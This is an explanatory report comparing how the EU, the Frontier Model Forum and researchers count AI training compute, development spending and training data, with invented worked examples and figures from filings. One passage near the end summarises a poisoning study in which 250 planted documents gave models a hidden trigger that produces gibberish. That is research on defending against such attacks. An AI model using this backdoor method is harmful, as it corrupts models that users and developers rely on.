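| Generating synthetic data | No rule | Include, unless the data are public | Exclude if other models could use the data | Include |
| Rejected samples | No rule | Include, unless the data are public | Same as other synthetic data | Include |
| Training a teacher model | No rule | Exclude | Exclude, unless teacher and student train each other | Include |
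| Discarded branches | Exclude | Exclude if they only taught the staff something | Exclude | Include |
| Failed experiments | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | Depends on the meaning of "upstream" |
| Recomputation | Exclude | Exclude | No explicit rule | Include |
| Safety work | No general rule | Exclude testing; include training | Exclude testing; include training | Rules should not discourage it |

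### Synthetic data and teacher models

The AI Act's preamble lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count towards training compute, which left the Commission little choice but to include it. The Commission therefore also counts the compute used to generate rejected samples. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed them all to find those 10. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public material.

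Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data if that data could also train other models. They compare such data to text written by people, which nobody converts into FLOP, and point out that an auditor would struggle to identify which model had generated it. They also want the compute count to be the same whether a company generates its data or buys it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble suggests including this compute.

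Under the public-data exemption, developers can lower their totals by publishing data. Few are likely to do this with their most valuable data, because competitors could then train on it too.

The Commission does not extend this exemption to public model weights, so a developer that starts from an existing model's weights has to add the compute that went into them. Erben and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a developer builds one mixture-of-experts model out of ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP. They would count only the largest of the ten, which gives a starting total of 10²⁵ FLOP, while the Commission's rule gives 10²⁶. They chose the lower figure for practicality and because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities, but they admit that a developer could use this method of counting to hide compute.

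The largest differences concern teacher models, whose output trains a student model in distillation. The Commission leaves out the compute that trained the teacher but counts the forward passes in which the teacher generates private training data. Erben and colleagues reach much the same result for teachers that don't change during distillation. They argue that nobody can reliably measure how much of the teacher's training ended up in the student. A developer that rents its teacher from another company may not know how much compute was used to train it.

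The case for counting the teacher is that a developer could otherwise train a very large model, keep it inside the company and sell a smaller student whose low official total understates what it can do. Casper and colleagues want to close this kind of loophole. The latest version of their paper still says the Commission's draft counts teacher models, but the final guidelines exclude them. The draft, the AI Office's *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the Obligations of Providers* (2025), was an April consultation paper with a warning that it did not prejudge the final decision.

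Excluding the teacher model's compute is easier to administer, but it leaves out information that a regulator would want. A rule could require developers who know the teacher's compute to report it separately from the student's total.

### Discarded branches and failed experiments

A branch is a version of a model that developers train to try something out. The Frontier Model Forum excludes abandoned branches from training compute because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues regard these branches as contributions to general knowledge, much like earlier research by other people. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans".

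These exclusions can remove most of a company's research computing from the count. The research group Epoch AI studied three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs made up less than half of each company's spending on research and development compute.

The exclusions are also hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule on rejected samples. Suppose a developer trains ten branches and releases the best. It needed the other nine to make that choice, just as it needed the 90 rejected samples to find the best 10. The Commission counts the compute used for the rejected samples, but a developer could argue that the nine branches are excluded because its staff only used them to learn which version to keep.

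Casper and colleagues object to excluding discarded branches, but their first principle doesn't settle whether to count them, since a discarded branch may not be upstream of anything. A workable rule would have to specify whether choosing between branches makes the discarded ones part of the project.

### Recomputation and safety work

The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputation because it saves memory without making the model more capable. If recomputation were counted, a developer with less memory could report up to a third more compute than another developer training an identical model. Casper and colleagues object to this exclusion too. Counting recomputation would make the total easier to check against the chips' activity, but the Forum's choice seems better for measuring capability.

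The Commission does not count compute used for evaluations or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, as long as the work is purely diagnostic. Counting it would give a developer near a threshold a reason to test less. The Commission does count training a model to refuse dangerous requests, because that changes the model's parameters.

Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training from the compute count because it is as hard to separate from capability work as safety spending is. The Commission's line between testing and training is easier to apply. It leaves a penalty on safety training that an exemption would remove, but the penalty affects only developers close to a threshold.

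### How much error is acceptable?

The Commission lets a developer use any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The developer must also document its assumptions and uncertainties. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, lists this margin among the changes from the draft. The margin gives developers room to estimate a total before training finishes. It also makes the threshold less exact, because a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be within the margin when the true total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

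The choice of method alone can use up most of that margin. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. When two estimates differ by that much, a developer's error is 29% of the figure it reports if it reports the higher one and the lower is correct, and 40% if it reports the lower one and the higher is correct.

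They would therefore require developers to calculate both estimates and combine them. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean, but its annex uses the harmonic mean. For estimates of 1 and 1.4, these give 1.18 and 1.17, so the inconsistency hardly matters when the estimates are that close.

The Frontier Model Forum's narrower allowance lets developers ignore minor operations, such as normalising values between layers, if the omissions together change the total by less than 5%. It does not set an accuracy requirement for other parts of the calculation, such as the developer's estimate of utilisation.

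Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. This exemption could cover a lot of important work. They estimate that one stage of post-training for Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learned from worked examples, used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, they estimate that post-training used about 20% of the total compute.

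### One project under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and utilisation is 40%. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds:

20,000 × 5.184 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The developer then uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for later training. It has also used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate private synthetic data that other models could use, 8 × 10²⁵ to train its own teacher model, and 3 × 10²⁵ on branches it discarded.

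| Invented figures, × 10²⁵ FLOP | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Later training | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Synthetic data | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Teacher model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Discarded branches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 17.6 |

All four totals are above the EU's current threshold of 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶, which the project would exceed only under the last set of rules.

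The last total exceeds 10²⁶ only because it includes the teacher model. Leaving that out lowers the total to 9.6 × 10²⁵, while leaving out only the discarded branches lowers it to 14.6 × 10²⁵. The Commission's 30% margin could not raise 6.6 × 10²⁵ above 10²⁶, since a 30% increase gives only 8.6 × 10²⁵.

The Forum's column is the least certain because the brief has no rule for counting synthetic data or the teacher, so both are entered as zero. A developer that included both would report 14.6 × 10²⁵ without contradicting the brief.

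The main run's compute is also uncertain. If the 40% is hardware utilisation and the developer recomputed everything, the run comes to only 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP excluding the repeated work. A filing that listed each line separately and stated the type of utilisation would let a regulator calculate the total under any of these rules.

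## How is spending on AI development counted?

A cost in dollars depends on even more choices than a total in FLOP. The main run of the invented project above uses 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours. In this example, each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the servers, network and building.

| Method (all figures invented) | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cash to buy the cluster | 20,000 × $40,000 | $800 million |
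| Market rental value | 28.8 million chip-hours × $2.50 | $72 million |
| Amortised hardware, four-year life | $800 million × 60 days ÷ 4 years | $33 million |
| Amortised hardware, six-year life | $800 million × 60 days ÷ 6 years | $22 million |
| Four-year hardware plus electricity | $33 million + $3 million | $36 million |
| The same, plus experiments and staff | 3 × $36 million + $40 million | $148 million |

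Amortisation spreads the price of the equipment over the years the company expects to use it. The electricity figure assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and that electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The last row assumes that experiments took twice as much chip time as the final run and that staff cost $40 million.

All six figures are defensible. The cash figure shows how much money the developer had to raise, but most of that money bought computing for later projects. The amortised figure is closest to what would appear in the company's accounts. If the chips stood idle a fifth of the time, charging that idle time to the run would raise the amortised figure from $33 million to $41 million.

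Rental value treats owners and renters alike. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used it for this or a similar reason. The bill's threshold combined 10²⁶ FLOP with a training cost of $100 million, calculated at average cloud prices when training began. The hypothetical run would cost less than $100 million by this measure, and by every other method in the table except the cash price and the full project cost.

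Rental prices for chips change quickly. Dwarkesh writes in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that spot prices, the prices for renting chips at short notice, have risen more than 40% since February 2026. He also cites a report that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips. That is about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice the spot price, because a developer needs security and a large connected cluster. A rule based on "market price" would have to specify a market, such as the spot market or the market for large, secure clusters.

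### Epoch AI's method

Most published training costs are outside estimates, and the best-known method is Epoch AI's. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues, describes it. They first take the number of chip-hours from the developer's disclosure or calculate it from an estimate of training compute. They then price the chips, add the cost of servers and networking, and count the value that the hardware loses during training as a cost of the run. Finally, they add the cost of electricity.

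Under this method, hardware loses about 28% of its value a year, the rate at which newer chips improve on price, rather than losing value in equal yearly amounts. The hypothetical training run then costs about $41 million if the cluster is new and about $22 million if it is two years old. The difference makes economic sense because older chips are worth less, but a developer could lower its reported cost by training on older equipment.

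For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, this method gives about $40 million, while the rental method gives about $78 million. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so the figures for Google's models rely on an estimate of what the chips would have cost.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole project, including experiments and staff, for four models, one of which was GPT-4. Staff costs, including pay in shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total, and energy made up 2% to 6%. A rule that left out staff could therefore omit nearly half the cost, far more than one that left out energy.

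One study found that the amortised cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts growth in the cost of leading-edge AI at 2- to 3.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI's more recent work mostly covers companies and data centres. *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so its annual cost depends far more on the assumed life of the equipment than on the price of electricity.

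### The final run is a small part of the bill

Epoch has also estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. Of about $7 billion, some $5 billion went to research and development and most of the rest to running models for users. The final training runs of released models accounted for only around a tenth of the research and development spending, and the rest went to experiments, unreleased models and other research. The exact share is uncertain because Epoch based the totals on press reports and estimated the cost of the final runs itself, but those runs would have to cost several times Epoch's estimate to make up most of the research and development spending.

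DeepSeek's figure for its V3 model shows how small a narrowly defined cost can be. In its December 2024 technical report, the Chinese developer counted 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s and priced them at an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

Pre-training took 2.664 million of the GPU hours, training on longer texts 119,000, and post-training 5,000. DeepSeek stated that the published cost excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out staff and does not represent the cash cost of the equipment. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which at a hypothetical price of $30,000 each would cost about $61 million, 11 times the published figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in all, but this outside estimate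 covers far more than one model.

In the weeks after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, many reports gave the $6 million as R1's cost. That figure was the cost of V3, whose base version was the starting point for R1. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a separate figure for R1 in *Nature*, about $294,000. This covers an experimental forerunner called R1-Zero ($202,000), the creation of training data ($10,000) and R1 itself ($82,000), but not the base model. Building R1 from scratch, including the base model, would cost about $5.9 million at DeepSeek's rental rate, excluding research costs.

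DeepSeek's work on V3 and R1 overlapped. During V3's post-training, DeepSeek used reasoning examples from an internal model in the R1 series, so some of the work on R1 contributed to the finished V3. The V3 base also contributed to the finished R1. A ledger for each model would need a rule to stop DeepSeek from counting the shared work twice or leaving it out of both.

### What Anthropic's filing contains

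Anthropic has disclosed its costs more fully than any other leading American developer, because it had to do so before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, on 26 October. It amended the filing on 2 November to add third-quarter figures and on 10 November to add a price range. The shares began trading on 19 November.

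Anthropic's IPO filing has a single company-wide total for compute and infrastructure. It was $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, and $18.808 billion for the nine months to September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The nine-month figure is more than half of Anthropic's $34.502 billion in operating expenses. The third-quarter total was therefore $9.863 billion, more than the first two quarters combined. These interim figures are unaudited.

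Anthropic spreads this compute over several lines of its accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* explains that cost of revenue covers running Claude for paying customers. Research and development covers training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude. Tom's Hardware used the published lines to estimate the parts that Anthropic did not disclose:

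| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 | Filing |
| Cost of revenue | 1.02 | 2.38 | Filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | Tom's Hardware's estimate |

By this estimate, at least 66% of the compute bill in early 2026 went to training, research and internal use. That share covers more than training. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write software, they are running a finished model, but the cost falls under research and development. Such use is probably large. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* repeats Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September. The accounting category may be about right for a limit on research compute,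 because this work helps to build the next model, but it is much too broad for a count of training compute.

The reported cost of serving customers also depends on how a company treats free users. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* relays a report by The Information on Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after server costs. The 2024 margin was minus 94% with paying users alone and minus 109% with free users included. Serving customers therefore cost $209 for every $100 of revenue if free access is counted as part of that cost, or $194 if it is counted as something else, such as marketing.

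### One pool of chips

In its filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. The split covers billions of dollars. Investors can see its result in the cost of revenue, but they can't recalculate it or derive the cost of any one Claude model.

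The method matters more when chips in the same pool have different prices. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The short-term compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts and made up about half of the quarter's compute bill.

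Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute at $1 each under a long contract. Customer demand rises, so it rents another 30 units at $2, which brings the bill to $160. Customers use 50 units and research uses 80. The developer could divide the bill in at least three ways:

| Allocation rule (invented figures) | Serving customers | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the average price | $62 | $98 |
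| Customers pay for the expensive chips | $80 | $80 |
| Research pays for the expensive chips | $50 | $110 |

When customer demand leads a developer to rent extra chips, it seems fair to count the cost as spending on customers. It would be equally fair to count it as spending on research, since the developer could have met the demand by doing less research. A developer could easily meet a safety quota or pace limit stated in dollars by choosing which activities get the cheap chips, so such a rule would work better in chip-hours or FLOP.

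These prices also make spending a poor measure of growth in compute. Anthropic's compute spending rose by roughly 78% from the second quarter to the third, judging by the ratio of revenue to compute spending that Tom's Hardware reports. Since about half of the third-quarter spending went to more expensive capacity, the amount of compute probably rose by less.

### Suppliers that are also investors

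Anthropic buys much of its compute from companies that own part of it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports, citing Bloomberg, that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and that both have conditionally promised more. According to the filing, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036. Rijo reports that its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion in the October version of the filing to $121.3 billion a week later. In November, a group of suppliers bought a further $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists them as AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

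These ties make the recorded price of compute harder to interpret. A supplier that wants to help a developer can charge it less for chips or pay more for its shares. The two may be worth the same to the companies, but only the discount lowers the recorded cost of compute. American accounting rules require companies to disclose material dealings with related parties, which can include large shareholders, but don't require them to restate the price at what an unrelated buyer would have paid. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic warns in the filing of possible conflicts of interest, though that doesn't show that any particular price was unusual. A regulator that wanted comparable costs could ask for the quantity of compute as well as the price, and apply one standard rate to every developer's quantity.

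OpenAI's accounts raise the same difficulty, though OpenAI has not filed them publicly. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes an audited 2025 statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders.

### Commitments, estimates and leaks

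Some reports about Anthropic's spending include figures much larger than $18.8 billion, but most of these are for promised future purchases of computing. Anthropic put the total for these purchases at $895.4 billion in its 2 November amendment and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the later total falls due in the year to September 2027 and that much of the rest extends through 2045.

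Even this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Before the amendment, journalists had to calculate their own totals. MarketWatch arrived at up to $807 billion by adding firm commitments to spending that might never happen. Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus. IBTimes UK warns against treating these two figures as interchangeable, since they cover different contracts on different terms.

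None of these sums is a cost of developing AI in 2026. A regulator might still want them because they show how much capacity a developer expects to have, but they should be recorded separately from spending.

The filing also allows a check on earlier outside estimates. Epoch AI used reports by The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to research and development and $2.7 billion to inference. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* cites the leaked draft as showing $7.3 billion for infrastructure that year. If the two figures cover the same spending, Epoch's total was about 7% too low. The comparison doesn't test Epoch's split between research and inference.

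A narrower leak was a poorer guide to total spending. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* quotes Zitron's figure of $2.66 billion for Anthropic's Amazon bill in the first nine months of 2025. Sacra, a research firm, puts the company's total compute and infrastructure expense for the same period at $4.381 billion. Zitron had said that his figure excluded Google, and the comparison suggests that it covered about 60% of the total.

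### Two Hong Kong prospectuses

MiniMax and Zhipu (the developer called Z.ai above) went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses are more useful than Anthropic's in one respect, because they let a reader separate research compute, inference compute and staff. Epoch converted the figures into dollars and set them beside its earlier estimate for Anthropic:

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 (estimate) | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Zhipu, January–June 2025 |
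|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research and development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |

Research and development compute made up 42% of expenses at Anthropic, 45% at MiniMax and 59% at Zhipu. The Anthropic and MiniMax figures are similar but rest on different kinds of evidence, and the figures cover periods of different lengths.

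The inference row is harder to compare. Zhipu spent about 20 times as much on research compute as on inference, while MiniMax spent less than four times as much. One reason is that Zhipu earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' machines, so the customers paid much of the cost of running them. A regulator that used inference spending to judge how widely people use a model would underestimate the use of Zhipu's models.

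Company-wide filings are much less useful for Google and Meta, because their accounts combine frontier AI with advertising, cloud services and everything else that runs in their data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had computing power equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains that the range is so wide because nobody outside Google knows how it divides compute between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs. A rule that counted only owned equipment would greatly understate how much compute those developers use.

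### Where accounting rules limit comparison

American and international accounting rules differ on several points that matter for AI.

**Research and development.** Under American rules, a company generally records research and development as an expense when it does the work. International rules do the same for research, but they require a company to treat development spending as an asset once the project meets six conditions, including that it is technically feasible and will probably bring in money. The company then spreads the cost over the asset's useful life. Suppose two developers each spend $36 million on identical training runs at the start of a year. The one using American rules records a $36 million expense at once. If the one using international rules met the conditions and chose a two-year life for the model, it would record an $18 million expense in each of the two years. Many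 developers would have trouble showing before a run ends that it will succeed, so the difference may often be small.

American rules have exceptions for software, and the rule depends on whether the company will sell the software or use it to provide a service. Under the 2025 test for in-house software, a company starts to record an asset once it has committed funds and completion is probable. Unresolved uncertainties about novel features count against completion being probable. A new frontier model seems to have such uncertainties, but a routine update might not, and the standard doesn't settle the matter for AI models. The new test becomes compulsory for financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, but companies may adopt it sooner, so until then two American developers could be following different versions.

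**Equipment life.** Both sets of rules let a company estimate how long its equipment will last. Alphabet uses six years for servers. In 2025 Meta moved to five and a half, while Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. When a company changes its estimate, it applies the new one from then on and doesn't restate earlier years. Its recorded cost per chip-hour can therefore change suddenly even if nothing in the data centre has changed.

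A computing contract may count as a service or a lease, depending largely on whether the customer controls particular machines. American rules divide leases into two kinds. An operating lease usually produces an even operating cost each year. A finance lease resembles buying the equipment with a loan, so part of the cost appears as interest, outside operating expenses. International rules treat nearly all of a customer's leases like finance leases. Anthropic has both operating and finance leases, and National Law Review found that the company had changed how it classified its obligations between its first confidential draft and the public filing.

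The mix of rented and owned hardware is also changing. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* describes Anthropic Direct, a programme in which the company obtains chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and installs them in rented data centres instead of relying solely on cloud providers. As in the invented run, moving from renting to owning can halve the recorded cost of the same work but require far more cash upfront.

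From 2027, another American rule will require public companies to show how much of each main expense line consists of staff pay, depreciation and a few other items. The required categories do not include rented compute. A developer that owns its chips will therefore reveal part of its hardware cost as depreciation, while one that rents them can include its rental costs under "other".

Rules for regulatory accounts could remove most of these differences by prescribing one equipment life, one treatment of leases and one allocation rule. The developer would also have to file a reconciliation, a table that explains each difference from its published accounts. Without one, an official who saw $33 million in the regulatory accounts and $22 million in the published ones could not tell whether the published figure was lower because it assumed a longer equipment life or because it left out some chips.

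## Can training data be accounted for in the same way?

Common rules could make chip-hours and dollars roughly comparable between companies. Training data is harder to account for because it has no natural unit. Developers can count it in tokens, documents, bytes, hours of human work or licence fees, and the same datasets can rank differently depending on the unit.

Measuring data in tokens is useful for anyone who also wants to check training compute, since the formula 6 × P × D needs a token count. But developers' software splits text differently, so the same text can give different token counts. Measuring in bytes avoids this problem, but an hour of video can take up as many bytes as a thousand books. Document counts don't account for length, since a document can be a one-line comment or a long novel.

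Hours of labelling measure effort but not skill. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for an OpenAI contractor took home $1.32 to $2 an hour. A developer may pay a doctor or programmer 50 times as much for an hour of writing example answers. Licence fees depend on the seller's bargaining power, and developers have paid nothing for most of the web data they use.

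Suppose a developer has two datasets of a billion tokens each:

| Invented figures | Forum posts | Chemistry solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Scraped from the web | Written by paid specialists |
| Tokens | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Documents | 5 million | 500,000 |
| Bytes | 4 billion | 3 billion |
| Hours of human work | Almost none | 1 million |
| Cost | $20,000 | $80 million |
| Compute for one pass, 100-billion-parameter model | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

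The forum posts and the chemistry solutions are the same size in tokens and compute, but the chemistry solutions cost 4,000 times as much. The forum posts would probably change little in a model that had already trained on trillions of similar tokens. The chemistry solutions could make the model much better at chemistry, including any dangerous chemistry they cover.

Experiments confirm that equal amounts of data can have different effects. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face trained small models with the same design on 350 billion tokens each. A model trained on general web text scored 33% on a test of broad knowledge and 46% on school science questions. A model trained on web pages selected for their educational value scored 37% and 57%.

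A tiny amount of training data can cause harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that planting 250 malicious documents in training data was enough to make models of every size they tried produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, the documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens, far too little to show up in any total.

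### What developers have to publish

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the fields. They cover all stages of training, including post-training:

| Part of the template | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model and release date; types of data, with a size range for each; kinds of content; languages; latest collection date |
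| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether it has licences from rights holders, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped data | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages); dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
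| User data | Whether it trained on users' chats or data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any, and which models generated it |
| Other sources | A description, for example of data labelled by people |
| Processing | How it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content |

The Commission requires only ranges for the size of training data. For text, a provider ticks less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It may use another unit instead, and it may leave out datasets that keep changing. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000. For a model with 100 billion parameters, it corresponds to between 6 × 10²⁰ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

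The top range has no upper limit, and frontier models are already in it. OpenAI ticked "More than 10 trillion tokens" in its *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, for a model released in December 2025. It ticked the same box for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and for GPT-6 Astra in September. Nobody can tell from these answers whether OpenAI's training data grew from one model to the next.

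Providers don't have to disclose how much of the data came from each source. The European Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, including how companies select and mix their data. The advocacy group Open Future had proposed precise figures for size and composition. It complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, settled for broad ranges.

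Even the lists of named datasets and domains depend on size. A provider has to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, that the provider used. At most 33 datasets of one type can meet that threshold, and a provider that used 40 of equal size would not have to name any. The domain list also favours big sites. A small site with detailed laboratory protocols could matter more for safety than a huge shopping site, but only the shopping site would be sure to appear.

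### What goes only to authorities

The more precise figures are in the *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice. Signatories fill it in and keep it. The AI Office can request items that it strictly needs for its work, for itself or for national authorities, and recipients must keep them confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive some descriptive fields, including data types, source categories and cleaning methods, but none of the quantities below.

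| Figure | Public summary | National authorities, on request | AI Office, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Three ranges for each type | One significant figure | Two significant figures |
| Training compute | Not included | Order of magnitude | Two significant figures |
| Training time | Not included | Four ranges | Days and chip-days, to one significant figure |
| Training energy | Not included | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same |
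| Compute for a sample inference task | Not included | Two significant figures | The same |

Providers report training, testing and validation data separately, but they choose the unit. One provider could count tokens and another documents, and both would have filled in the form correctly. In other fields, providers briefly describe how they obtained, labelled and cleaned the data, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and bias.

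An energy figure could be used to check the compute figure if it came from a meter. But *Annex XI* (2024), the part of the AI Act behind these fields, lets a provider that doesn't know its energy use estimate it from its computing resources. An error in the chip-hours would then affect both figures, and they would still agree. A provider can also enter "N/A" if its cloud or chip supplier withholds the information needed.

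Neither document has a field for licence fees, labelling costs or any other sum of money.

### How fully have providers filled in the template?

For the first assessment of training content summaries, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find four from smaller organisations and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

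They scored each one on up to 242 points, combined into marks for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored 93% and 97%, while Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. A high score can mean that a provider had few questions to answer. The developer Bria scored 87% and 95%, partly because it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little.

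The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That week, AI Accountability Lab counted 39 public summaries of training data and judged that 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't identify the version, so website owners could not check whether it included their pages. None mentioned the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

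By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80 training data summaries and 46 models without one. All six companies that had no summary in January had published at least one. None of their models scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra scored C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 scored C and D+.

These grades do not show that a company broke the law, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and counted optional fields as compulsory, to reward providers that disclose more. The missing domain lists are better evidence of non-compliance because the template clearly requires them from companies that crawl the web.

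Blank fields also limit comparison. Kieran Maynard, who compiled a dataset of the summaries in July 2026, found that Google had answered only three of six questions about its sources. He treats the other three as "not stated" because a blank doesn't mean Google used no such data. Outsiders can't check the confidential forms for similar gaps.

### Data that costs little until later

Spending accounts leave out much training data because developers often acquire it without buying it. Scraping a website takes a little computing and staff time, however valuable the text. Developers can also get data from their users. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats with Claude unless they opted out. The cost of serving those users is partly a cost of acquiring data, but developers would normally record it as customer service or marketing.

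Even a licence fee may not be the price of training data alone. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's five-year deal with the publisher News Corp could be worth more than $250 million. The deal let OpenAI display articles in ChatGPT as well as train on them, and part of the payment was credit for using OpenAI's products. An accountant would have to divide the fee between training and display, and value the credits.

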